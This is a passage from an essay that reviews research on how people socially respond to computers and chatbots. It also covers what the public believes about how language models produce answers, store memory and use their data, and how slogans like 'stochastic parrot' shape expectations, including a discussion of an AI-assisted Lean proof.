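Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with the original scripts, 132 participants and an ordinary desktop computer. Participants gave the computer an average score of 5.7 whether they rated it on the same machine or on a different one, and the ratings given on the same machine were no more uniform. Heyselaar concluded that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. In the early 1990s even people who used a computer every day mostly wrote documents and email on it, so a computer that taught and praised was new to them.

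The new result is better evidence than the old one, because groups of ten easily produce exaggerated differences. It does not prove that the effect faded, since the effect may never have been as large as it looked in 1994. Heyselaar also suggests that students who are used to cloud services may have assumed that the two machines were connected, and so were polite on both. The scores are compatible with this, since both match the "polite" score from the original study. The replication left out the paper questionnaire, which might have settled the matter because no computer could read it.

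Other experiments, even from when computers were still fairly new, cast doubt on the idea that people treat computers the way they treat people. Shechtman and Horowitz gave everyone the same kind of scripted typed conversation, telling some that a program was answering and others that a person next door was, and presented the study as a challenge to Nass's view. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants deferred more to an interviewer they took to be human than to a computer interviewer, and tried harder to engage or appease the supposed human. If the cues alone triggered the response, it should have made little difference whether participants thought they were dealing with a person. Supporters of CASA can fairly reply that a weaker social response is still a social response, but they then have to give up the claim that people react to media and to real life in the same way.

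### When people see human traits in things

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) began from the fact that people anthropomorphise some things more than others, and at some times more than others. In *On Seeing Human* they named three factors:

- **Knowledge that comes to mind.** People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret an unfamiliar thing. The more it looks or acts like a person, the more readily they do so, and knowing how it really works gives them an alternative.
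- **The wish to understand and predict.** The authors call this effectance motivation. A thing that behaves unpredictably, or that matters to the user's plans, should seem more human.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact should find more of it in objects and animals.

Experiments support the second and third factors. Waytz and colleagues reported in 2010 that people anthropomorphised gadgets more when the gadgets seemed unpredictable, and that thinking of a thing in human terms made it seem easier to predict. Epley's group reported in 2008 that lonelier people described gadgets in more human terms.

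The theory easily explains Heyselaar's result. A desktop computer in 2022 was familiar, fairly predictable and offered little company, so all three factors were low. But unless someone had measured the three factors beforehand, the theory could also have explained the opposite result as an effect of the teaching role and the praise. Its firmest predictions are about people or situations that differ in one factor while the machine stays the same.

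Research on how people perceive minds is more about what people think than what they do. In one study that asked people to rate the minds of various beings, a robot scored low on experience, such as feeling pain, and moderate on agency, such as self-control. Critics of the approach have pointed out that people can't work out how to greet a robot from a rating like that.

### Beliefs as a tool for prediction

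The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we work from its materials and the laws of physics, the design stance when we assume it will work as its maker intended, and the intentional stance when we consider what it ought to believe and want in its situation and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player facing a computer has little use for the physics of its circuits and may not know its program, but can often guess its next move by assuming that it "wants" to protect its queen and "sees" the threat.

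Dennett applied the intentional stance even to a thermostat, which one can describe as believing that the room is too cold and wanting it warmer. For him, a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and well, and the thermostat is a minimal case. So a person who says that the thermostat "thinks" it is cold need not be confused. Kempton's farmer called his furnace "she" and still correctly understood how it switched off.

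Dennett was explaining when such talk is justified, not why people thank machines. Still, his view suggests that users will describe a machine in mental terms when this helps them predict it, and stop when another description works better, as when the screen goes dark and they check the plug. It also suggests that they will make mistakes when the mental description fails, as Pea's students did when they took something like the intentional stance towards an IF statement and expected HELLO. Dennett's account fits the way people talk about machines much better than it fits their politeness, because flattering a computer on a questionnaire does not help them predict what it will do.

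Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, watched children argue over this kind of talk. In *The Second Self* (1984), a boy called Robert loses to Merlin, a handheld electronic toy that plays tic-tac-toe, calls it a cheater and throws it into the sand. Two other boys tell him that Merlin does not know whether it cheats and would not know if he broke it, because it is not alive. Jenny, a six-year-old girl, says Merlin cannot have cheated at all, because "knowing is part of cheating."

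The psychologist Jean Piaget had found that children decide whether something is alive mainly by its movement, especially whether it moves by itself. Turkle argued that computers changed how children decide. A toy that plays a game without moving can't be judged by its movement, so the children asked whether it knew, thought or felt. Many older children accepted that computers think but not that they have feelings. Turkle drew her examples from long observation and did not count how many children held each view, so they show the kinds of argument children use but not how common each one is.

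When Robert called Merlin a cheater, he was expressing what it was like to lose to it, and the word may have helped him guess that it would win again. Jenny took the word as a claim about what goes on inside the toy, and that claim was false. Adults who say that their phone "hates" them are usually speaking as Robert did, so researchers who take such remarks literally will overestimate how many people believe that machines have minds.

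### Playing along with a character

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, start from a scene involving Smooth, an English-speaking robot that serves drinks, and three Danish adults. When Smooth says "Cheers!", one of them, whom they call Beth, answers "Cheers", raises her glass and laughs, though the robot has no arms and cannot drink. She then turns aside and talks about it in Danish, which would be rude in front of an English-speaking guest. If she were applying social rules automatically, she should not drop them so easily.

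Their answer is that people see a social robot much as they see a puppet or an actor. A person looking at Michelangelo's *David* can attend to the marble, to the statue, or to the young man about to fight Goliath. A robot is likewise a piece of machinery, a depiction made from that machinery, and the character it depicts. Beth toasted the character and then talked about the machine. An audience at *Hamlet* is horrified when Polonius dies but doesn't call an ambulance, because they know the death is acted. Unlike Polonius, the character depicted by a robot or a ventriloquist's dummy seems to be in the room, so people can talk to it.

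If this is right, people should switch between the character and the machine quickly and without embarrassment. They should ignore features that don't belong to the character, such as Smooth's missing arms. They should also differ in how willing they are to play along, and one of Beth's companions stood back and watched the robot from the corner of his eye. The account also fits ELIZA, whose script caricatured a therapist. On this view, the secretary could talk to the therapist while knowing it was a program.

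Clark and Fischer's most detailed evidence comes from a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues. Ninety children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that talked and offered hugs, and then answered 40 questions. Sixty per cent said Robovie had feelings, yet 89% said a person could sell it. When asked whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. One called it "half living, half not". Clark and Fischer think the name "Robovie" meant the character when participants said it had feelings, and the machine when they said it could be sold.

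A simpler explanation, however, is that children may think of Robovie as a sort of animal. Most children know that pets have feelings and are bought and sold, so a child who thought of Robovie this way would say yes to both questions without separating a character from a machine. The uncommitted answers about whether Robovie is alive are harder to explain this way, since a pet is plainly alive.

In replies published by the journal, some researchers also objected that people immersed in an interaction treat robots as real social agents, and others that general abilities explain the behaviour without a special way of handling depictions. Asking people may not settle the question, because, as *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* (Rueben, 2023) argues, they may be unable to observe how they interpret a robot, so their reports could be incomplete or wrong. If so, behaviour such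 as Beth's switch to Danish is better evidence. The depiction account also explains little about Nass's plain tutoring computer or Turkle's Merlin, since neither depicted anyone.

### How people behave with chatbots

Chatbots based on language models produce far more human-like conversation than a 1994 tutoring program, so they ought to bring out any social habits people have. The evidence from real conversation logs is mixed. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that people used "please" and "thank you" more than the models did. But people used "please" less in their first message than in later ones, although good manners usually call for it in a first request to a stranger. The paper suggests that people begin as if typing into a search engine and change their manner as the exchange starts to feel like a conversation. Most of their thanks came in the last message.

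Other evidence points to less courtesy. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) cites earlier findings that politeness towards AI declines over a conversation, and faster than it does between people. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model labelled almost 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot. It rated the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of them and polite in 5.6%. Blunt does not mean rude, and colleagues can be blunt with each other in short messages about work. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone follows a rule of politeness without thinking.

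People's warmth toward machines seems to hold up better than their politeness. In 1995, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, by Nass, Moon and colleagues, tested 48 participants with "dominant" or "submissive" computers to see whether people prefer a machine that resembles them, as they often prefer similar people. A recent paper, *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, tested the same idea with language models in three experiments. The researchers instructed a model to imitate anxiety in the first, extroversion in the second, and a participant's whole personality profile in the third. People felt closer to the model when it resembled them, though they knew they were talking to an AI with no mental life. In two of the experiments, the tone of their own messages also shifted.

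This is the clearest modern evidence that people can respond socially to something they know is a machine, but it fits several explanations. People could be acting from a habit learned with other people, or enjoying a likeable character. The three-factor theory also allows for it, because users can more easily apply what they know about themselves to a model that resembles them.

People treat machines less like people when money is at stake. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 3,552 people played two-player economic games and were less fair, trusting and cooperative when a language model was involved. Caring less about a machine's welfare does not fully explain this, because the choices still affected another person. *One size fits all?* likewise reports that people were less considerate towards robots than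 towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

Heyselaar expects people to stop treating chatbots socially as the novelty wears off. A study from before the current models gives this some support. People talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it as less likeable, less believable and less intimate each time. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on customer-service messages and found that a conversational, human style still made a chatbot seem more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than before. Effectance motivation, however, suggests that people should go on describing chatbots in human terms even after they have stopped saying "please", because a chatbot remains less predictable than a desktop computer however used to it they become.

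Mindless habit and deliberate pretence also lead to opposite predictions about tired or distracted users. Reeves and Nass held that automatic social responses take no effort, but that deliberately treating a thing as human is hard to keep up when something else demands attention. Imagining a character also takes effort. If people respond to a chatbot at least as warmly when they are busy with a second task, that would favour habit. If they respond less warmly but still follow the conversation, that would favour Clark and Fischer's account.

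## What does the public think a chatbot does when it answers?

People with almost any idea of how a chatbot produces its replies can be blunt or polite to it. Pollsters have used multiple-choice questions to try to measure how many people hold each idea, and other researchers have interviewed people to learn how they reason. The polls reach far more people, but the interviews help explain what people mean by their answers.

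### The Searchlight survey

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They weighted the sample to match the population. Their published analysis dealt mainly with attitudes to AI, but they also released the full dataset, which an education scholar used for the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

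Most people knew what a chatbot is for. Some 86% said that it writes and answers questions with text, and only a few thought that it mainly plays video games, controls robots or manages spreadsheets. They did much worse on how it works. These were the main answers to three further questions:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is the AI doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
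| | Guessing the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Nothing; a human in the background writes each answer | 6% |
| How did it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for writing | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up | 51% |
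| | The AI creates images in its mind | 21% |
| | Too many questions have overwhelmed the AI | 18% |

The most popular answer to the first of these questions is that a chatbot finds a stored, ready-made answer (the database-lookup belief). Another 21% chose a script, so about two-thirds of respondents picked an explanation in which the words of the reply existed before anyone asked the question.

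The pollsters counted only the first answer about learning as correct, but another is partly true, since people do write example answers for instruction tuning. While 39% said that the AI learned by reading huge amounts of text, only 28% said that it answers by predicting words, so at least 11% must believe that it learned by reading but answers in some other way. They may think that everything it read went into the database.

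Regular users did no better than others on how a chatbot answers. Among them, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. If "regular" means the 30% or so who used chatbots at least sometimes, the group has about 700 people and a margin of error of roughly six points, so using chatbots might still help a little. Frequent users and college graduates did better on how AI learns to write. People can't see how a model was trained from a chat window, so they may have learned this from news about training on books and articles.

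The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that Americans who claimed more experience with AI had similar views on regulating it to people who scored low on a knowledge test. This is indirect evidence of how well people understand AI, and the Institute campaigns for stricter regulation.

### How firm are these beliefs?

The four shares for how a chatbot answers add up to 100%, so people who had no idea still had to choose an answer, and 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot. If everyone had guessed blindly, about 25% would have chosen word prediction, so the 28% who did probably include many lucky guessers. The other answers must also include many guesses, although guessing alone would not explain why 45% chose the database. Kempton's thermostat research raised a similar doubt, because students' answers shifted with whatever the researchers had just asked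 them.

An earlier quiz by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, gave a similar result. In 2023, 32% of US adults knew that LLMs produce answers from word patterns learned from internet text, IT-Online reported. The wording was different, so the two figures are not evidence of a decline, but there is also no sign that two more years of ChatGPT had taught many people how it works.

The question on "hallucination" tests vocabulary. A person can know that AI makes things up without knowing the technical word for it, so the answers don't show that half the public is unaware of this, as the blog post concludes. Those who chose "creates images in its mind" gave the word its ordinary meaning, much as beginners in Pascal give WHILE its ordinary English meaning. Among non-users, 52% chose the correct meaning, against 49% of users, a gap too small to mean much.

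How people interpret a nonsensical answer may matter more than whether they know the term for it. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Rapp and colleagues in which users with a computer-science background or long experience of LLMs treated such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had chosen to give it, and found it uncanny. *Error Imaginations*, a pilot study of two German focus groups with 24 part-time students, argues that people work out their own explanations for AI errors and use them to judge the risks.

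### Magic, a super searcher and a stochastic parrot

Interviews can show what people say when they aren't choosing from a list of answers. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews about privacy with 19 ChatGPT users, who drew and explained what happens to a message after they send it. The researchers sorted 18 of them into three groups.

Eight people saw ChatGPT as what the researchers call a "super searcher". One described the system breaking the question down, picking out keywords, searching a database for them and trying to combine what it found. Another imagined rules that match keywords to data from the internet, a third thought human staff helped produce the replies, and a fourth believed the stored data included other users' conversations.

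Four people saw ChatGPT as closer to magic, where a message goes in and an answer comes out. One woman called it a black box and said, "I never thought about that before." In a survey without a "don't know" option, she would have had to pick one of the four accounts, and the pollsters would have recorded her choice as her belief.

The remaining six described what the researchers call a "stochastic parrot", a phrase that critics of language models made popular. In their account, one trained model produces the reply word by word, partly by chance, based on the question and the words it has already generated. All six had technical backgrounds, and theirs was the account that the Searchlight pollsters counted as correct.

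People who see a chatbot as a super searcher think it puts an answer together after searching, whereas those with the database-lookup belief think it finds a ready-made one. People with the super searcher view would probably have ticked "looking up the exact answer in a database" as the nearest option, so the 45% in the survey likely includes both groups.

### Why a search seems plausible

An experiment from March 2023 shows how sensible people arrive at this view. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, Capra and Arguello (2023) gave ten university students a screen with an ordinary web search on the left and a chatbot on the right. The students had up to 20 minutes for each of three tasks, such as choosing five measures for comparing companies on the stock market. Whenever a student typed a search, the system also sent it to the chatbot, so the results and an answer appeared together.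 But the chatbot, an OpenAI model, had no access to the results and answered from its weights and the conversation so far.

Several students nevertheless decided that the chatbot was summarising the search results. One correctly noticed that some of its investing tips matched lists of tips among the results, but a model trained on many such lists will produce the same tips without having seen those particular pages. Another compared the chatbot's response to the short answer that Google sometimes shows above its links, which she assumed came from one of the first results. Two others had no idea how the chatbot worked. The study covered only ten students from one university, so it cannot show how common these beliefs are, and one researcher did the analysis in under a week. It does document a case in which the lookup explanation was definitely wrong but the evidence on the screen still seemed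 to support it.

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found similar reasoning in focus groups with laypeople. Participants built theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using a chatbot, and comparing it to familiar objects. These theories covered what the chatbot is like, where its knowledge comes from and what to expect of it, and they affected how participants used it.

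### Where people think their own words go

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants what OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does with the things people type. Eight thought that their messages served only to measure quality. In their view, OpenAI either checked whether users liked a reply or used the questions as an index for finding earlier replies that people had rated highly. Ten thought that their messages could become training data and so influence later replies, and eight of these ten expected them to influence other people's replies too. One gave no clear answer.

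Setting these answers beside the three ideas of how ChatGPT replies shows a difference between the groups:

| Idea of how ChatGPT answers | People | Own words measure quality | Own words become training data | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Super searcher | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stochastic parrot | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The numbers are tiny, and technical training probably explains both answers. Still, a person who knows that a model learns from text can easily see that it might learn from theirs. Someone who thinks a chatbot searches stored text would also have to assume that the company adds private chats to the store.

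Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them. One participant saw this when he typed a classmate's name into a coding assistant and it completed the line with the classmate's school ID number. Only three of the 19 participants raised this risk before the interviewer did. One woman, who thought her messages were used only to measure the quality of replies, could not see how a zip code she had typed might appear in someone else's reply. She was partly right, since companies do train models on people's ratings of replies, but that training can also use the text of the conversation, which the model may then memorise.

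Two other participants wrongly thought that their messages trained their own version of ChatGPT, which no one else used. One believed this because the replies improved during a conversation, when in fact the model just had more text to work with in its input. The other was reluctant to share her account in case someone else's questions spoiled her version.

Only five of the 19 knew they could stop OpenAI from training on their chats. When Zhang and colleagues did the study, in August 2023, switching off training in the settings also switched off the chat history. A separate form let people opt out of training and keep their history, but its link was in a help article, and none of the participants found it. Several others assumed they could exclude a single conversation, as with a browser's private mode, but the control applied to the whole account.

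When a chatbot uses other companies' services, it is harder for people to follow where their information goes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with two chatbots. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, and ChatGPT used a plugin from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where their information had gone. Their drawings fell into four types, which differed in the chatbot's role. In one type, the chatbot simply represented the company that made it.

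The drawings for ChatGPT and Expedia were simpler and more alike. People also trusted that arrangement more, even though users generally trust a company's own services more than outside ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher trust to the simpler mental model, but participants' opinions of Google could also explain it, since only Google's arrangement was run by a single company.

The question matters more for agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf. The blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) describes a study by Brachman and colleagues of what 24 participants from a large international technology company knew, and wanted to know, about an agentic chatbot. Judging by the technical participants in Zhang's interviews, this group probably knows more than the public does.

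### What people think a chatbot remembers

A chatbot's memory can mean the model's weights, the current conversation or outside storage, such as saved notes, and users often mistake one for another. In interviews about outside storage reported in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some people thought this memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought it was part of the model's training data, or an active process that worked on the information. Many said they did not know.

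The first idea is right for a chatbot that saves nothing between conversations. Users who hold it open a new chat when a chatbot gets stuck on a bad instruction, much as Norman's calculator users pressed CLEAR. This works, but it does not delete saved notes, so a later reply may take into account an illness that the person discussed in a chat they have since closed.

The notes a chatbot saves about a user are not always copies of what the user typed. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed the entries that ChatGPT had stored about its users. To trace where each entry came from, the paper compared it with the message that triggered it and with earlier parts of the conversation, using a language model to judge whether the entry followed logically from them. One entry records that the user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because they have little immediate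 access to doctors and are short of money. Most people would expect a list of saved facts, but this entry describes a person's circumstances and habits. The interviewees who thought of memory as an active process were therefore closer to the truth than anyone who pictures a transcript.

Memory has since become a research subject of its own. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about the memory feature and their privacy. *What should AI forget?* (2026) proposes rules for what AI systems should not keep, and cites two 2025 papers by Brennan Jones and colleagues on users' expectations of memory in AI agents.

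### When a chatbot does look things up

One criticism of the Searchlight survey is that its most popular wrong answer is now partly right. Many chatbots can search the web and write a reply from the pages they retrieve, and many people usually encounter AI this way. Ipsos' *National AI Usage Survey* (2026) asked 264 recent users of Gemini how they had reached it. More had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results (47%) than had typed a question into the Gemini app or website (39%). In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read such summaries, and 10% were not sure whether they did, according to the Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). A person who mostly sees AI as a paragraph above a list of links has good reason to say that it looks things up.

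However, the Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) reports that in the same month only 3% to 4% of 5,119 adults named search engines as the first technology that came to mind when they heard "AI", while about three in ten named chatbots. The Searchlight respondents may therefore have had a chatbot in mind rather than a search page, though a chatbot may also search.

The criticism also applies to the survey's "correct" answer, because guessing words from learned patterns leaves out the pages a chatbot may have just retrieved. Web search still doesn't make the lookup answer correct, because the model has to write the reply and can misreport an accurate page. It also doesn't explain why 21% chose a prewritten script, or why students in 2023 thought a chatbot was searching when it wasn't.

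The lookup belief also takes a new form when chatbots search the web. *Where Information Comes From*, by CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, draws on interviews with people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. They shared their screens and thought aloud. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information stored by humans. Most interviewees took links below an answer as proof that it was accurate, and few opened them every time. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Interviewees assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the sources, so the answer must match them. Only one wondered how much of an answer came from each source.

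Well over half of these users recalled getting wrong information at some point, though few could describe an example. They checked an answer when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake could have serious consequences, as with legal rights. Their most common check was to ask a second chatbot, which may repeat the first one's mistake if it was trained on the same text or found the same page.

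### What a better question would ask

The survey asked people to name a mechanism. A more useful question would ask what they expect to happen, because the three possible mechanisms lead to different expectations:

| Situation | If the chatbot finds a stored answer | If it writes from its weights alone | If it searches, then writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people ask the same question | Both get the same words | The wording may differ, and sometimes the answer | The same, and the pages found may differ too |
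| Someone asks about a book that does not exist | It reports that it found nothing | It may say so, or may describe the book anyway | It may find nothing and say so, or may describe a similar book |
| Someone asks for a poem about their own cat | It cannot write one | It can | It can |
| The answer includes a link | The page contains the answer | The model may have invented the link | The page usually exists, but may not support the answer |

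The row about the poem matters because believing that a chatbot looks up its answers can lead people to expect too little of it. Someone who thinks every reply must already exist somewhere has no reason to ask for a letter to their landlord, an explanation of a puzzling bill or advice on a problem nobody has described before. A survey that asks only whether people know about hallucination would miss this.

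Pollsters could describe each situation in a sentence and ask what is most likely to happen, with "I don't know" among the answers. They would have to say whether the chatbot can search the web, since the right answer depends on it. They could also ask how the chatbot produces its answer, but should let people choose more than one option, since some may think it searches and then writes. Asking a few respondents from each group to explain their choices aloud would show how many of them had a theory before the poll.

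They would also need to try every question on the chatbot the week of the survey, because a company can add search or replace the model without renaming the product. Last year's correct answer may then be wrong.

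## Is "it only predicts the next word" a better account?

The Searchlight pollsters asked what a chatbot does as it responds, and marked as correct the answer that it guesses the next words from patterns it learned. Experts and journalists often give the public a catchier version, calling a chatbot "just autocomplete", a "stochastic parrot", "a blurry JPEG of the web" or "the average of the internet", usually to talk people out of the idea that there is a mind at work. But people can still draw a false conclusion from a true account. One husband in Kempton's study had the right theory of the thermostat and wrongly inferred from it that turning the heat down at night saves nothing.

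### What the phrases first meant

Autocomplete is the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message. It is a fair comparison for pretraining, in which a model learns to give probabilities for the next token.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is about the problems with building ever larger language models, including their expense, energy use and reliance on huge, undocumented collections of text. The parrot appears late in the paper, in a passage about how people treat any fluent text as the words of someone who meant something by them. The paper argues that a language model learns only which forms of language go together, "without any reference to meaning", so the meaning comes from the reader, much as Weizenbaum had said of ELIZA's users. The danger is that people will trust text for which nobody is accountable. In one of the paper's examples,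 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the linguist Emily Bender explained what she and her co-authors meant by "stochastic parrots". They took the metaphor from the bird, but she now thinks the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source, because real parrots have some kind of inner life. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the phrase never implied word-for-word copying. When they were writing in late 2020, language models were mostly used as parts of larger systems such as speech transcription, where the information came from a human speaker.

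The JPEG comes from a 2023 *New Yorker* article by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. A JPEG file saves space by throwing away the fine detail of a photograph. In Simon Willison's (2023) summary of the analogy, ChatGPT is a lossy compression of a vast amount of information and fills the gaps with grammatical guesses. This explains why a chatbot may get the gist of an event right and the date wrong. A week later, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) objected that the compression is of a different kind. It treats all human writing as a random sample of what people could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the chatbot adds randomness back. On this analogy, a chatbot can produce text that nobody has written before, whereas a JPEG can only return a poorer copy of an existing picture.

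### How a slogan becomes a folk theory

Lin argues that such phrases become folk theories when people take them beyond their original scope and use them as complete accounts of what AI is. Researchers, editors and policymakers do this, as does the general public. For several of the resulting mistakes, he identifies the true point the mistake is based on and the two things people are confusing.

| Slogan | What it gets right | What it runs together | Wrong prediction it invites |
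|---|---|---|---|
| "Just autocomplete", "stochastic parrot" | Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token | The training task and the finished product, with its later training and tools | It can do nothing harder than produce likely wording |
| "The average of the internet" | Training fits common patterns | Everything the model could write and the one reply it gave | Its replies must be bland |
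| "It just memorises its training data" | Weights are compressed text, and models sometimes copy passages | The weights and a store of documents | Every reply is a copy of something |
| "Safety training is a removable filter" | Some products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and software around the model | Without the filter, a neutral model appears, with its abilities unchanged |
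| "It understands nothing" | Models lack bodies and human-like experience | Doing a task well and having a mind | It will fail wherever people need understanding |

Lin supports this with published tests and his own reading of the debate. He did not ask people who use the slogans what they expect of a chatbot, so the last column lists conclusions that the slogans suggest, and nobody has counted how many people draw them.

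There is good evidence that a language model's training task is a poor guide to what the finished product can do. GeneGPT, a system that let an OpenAI model query online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. All of them worked by predicting the next token.

The "average" slogan misdescribes how a model chooses. Suppose half the web pages about thermostats say that a higher setting warms a house faster and half say that it makes no difference. An average of the two would be an answer found on neither kind of page. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 picks one of them, and mentioning a heating engineer in the question will shift the odds. Replies are often bland, but Lin attributes this mostly to companies' choices, such as a low sampling temperature and training that favours cautious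 phrasing. One study he cites partly supports the slogan, though. Readers judged stories written with AI help to be individually more creative, but the stories were also more alike. "Average" reasonably describes what people get when they accept the first reply, but not the work of someone like the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with an AI system and exhibited about 20.

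The idea that safety training is a filter that can be removed to reveal a neutral model is half wrong. Safety training changes the model's weights, and no neutral model lies underneath, because the training text already favours some people's views. Bender, Gebru and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to, at a time when about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. They also note that another widely used collection left out every page containing any of some 400 "bad" words, which removed spaces where gay and transgender people talked about themselves. But much of the safety training can be removed in practice. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, outside groups retrained or edited them, and their versions answered politically sensitive questions while keeping most of R1's skill at reasoning. Someone who believes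 in the filter would have predicted this result, and would have been wrong only in calling the new versions neutral.

### Slogans in publishers' rules

To test whether slogans reach policy, Lin read the AI rules that large academic publishers had in force in April 2026. The Association for Psychological Science warned authors that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this treats language and science as opposites, as if a system built on word prediction could not also check its claims against sources. SAGE warned that some models lack information from after a certain year, which does not account for products that search the web. Both publishers worried about models reproducing chunks of existing text. Lin thinks this worry reflects the belief that a model is a giant lookup table, and that it distracts from the more common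 problem of models restating other people's ideas in new words.

Some of Lin's readings are harsh. The first warning covers only what models "can" do, and it is true. An author who follows it and checks every claim will not be harmed, whatever theory the editor had in mind. Lin's criticism is stronger for a sentence that both publishers used, that AI tools are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". This general claim about ability gives an editor no way to tell which tasks a particular system does well, and it will mislead a reviewer who assumes that a clever argument must have come from a person.

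### What the phrase predicts about mathematics

Suppose someone knows only that a chatbot predicts the next word and wonders whether a chatbot could prove a famous open conjecture. Two lines of reasoning suggest that it couldn't.

One argument that a next-word predictor could not prove a new theorem is that it can only repeat text it has seen, and nobody has yet written the proof down. Another is that one false step can ruin a proof, and a long proof has many steps. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich (2025) supposes that a model gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time. If a proof needs 1,000 steps and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all are right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

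On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified that the proof is correct. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checking programs accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports checking all 175,187 files and finding no errors.

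The first line of reasoning failed because producing text one word at a time does not limit what the text can contain. The probability of any passage is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For three tokens:

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b, given a) × P(c, given a and b)

A perfect predictor of the next token would therefore be a perfect writer of whole texts, including proofs. Mathematicians also write their proofs one symbol after another. A real model is limited by the quality of its probabilities. "It only predicts the next word" gives no information about that quality, and it applies equally to the chatbots of 2023 and to Claude in 2026.

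The second line of reasoning assumes that nobody catches an error before the end. If a program such as Lean rejects each false step and the model tries again, a step that succeeds 99% of the time takes about 1.01 attempts on average, and 1,000 steps take about 1,010. Kontorovich expected something like this, arguing that mathematicians could not rely on a machine that wrote 100 papers a day with one of them wrong, but could rely on one that produced ten a year with machine-checked proofs. However, the checker does not explain all of the success. It rejects false steps without showing which true ones help complete the proof, so a program that typed at random would never have finished.

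Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the result amazing but argued that AI could not have produced it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he notes that a gifted mathematician guided the work for months. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Claude produced the proof from a single prompt. But it doesn't support the claim that Claude is just a parrot, because Alpöge had no finished proof for it to repeat.

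Experts' more careful theories have also aged quickly. In August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considered in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* whether models are mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. He rejected the idea because they also find difficult proofs. He still doubted that they were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, since machines that fast would then be producing a flood of results. He expected his assessment to become outdated. In October, OpenAI released hundreds more solutions, according to De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

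### Underestimating machines

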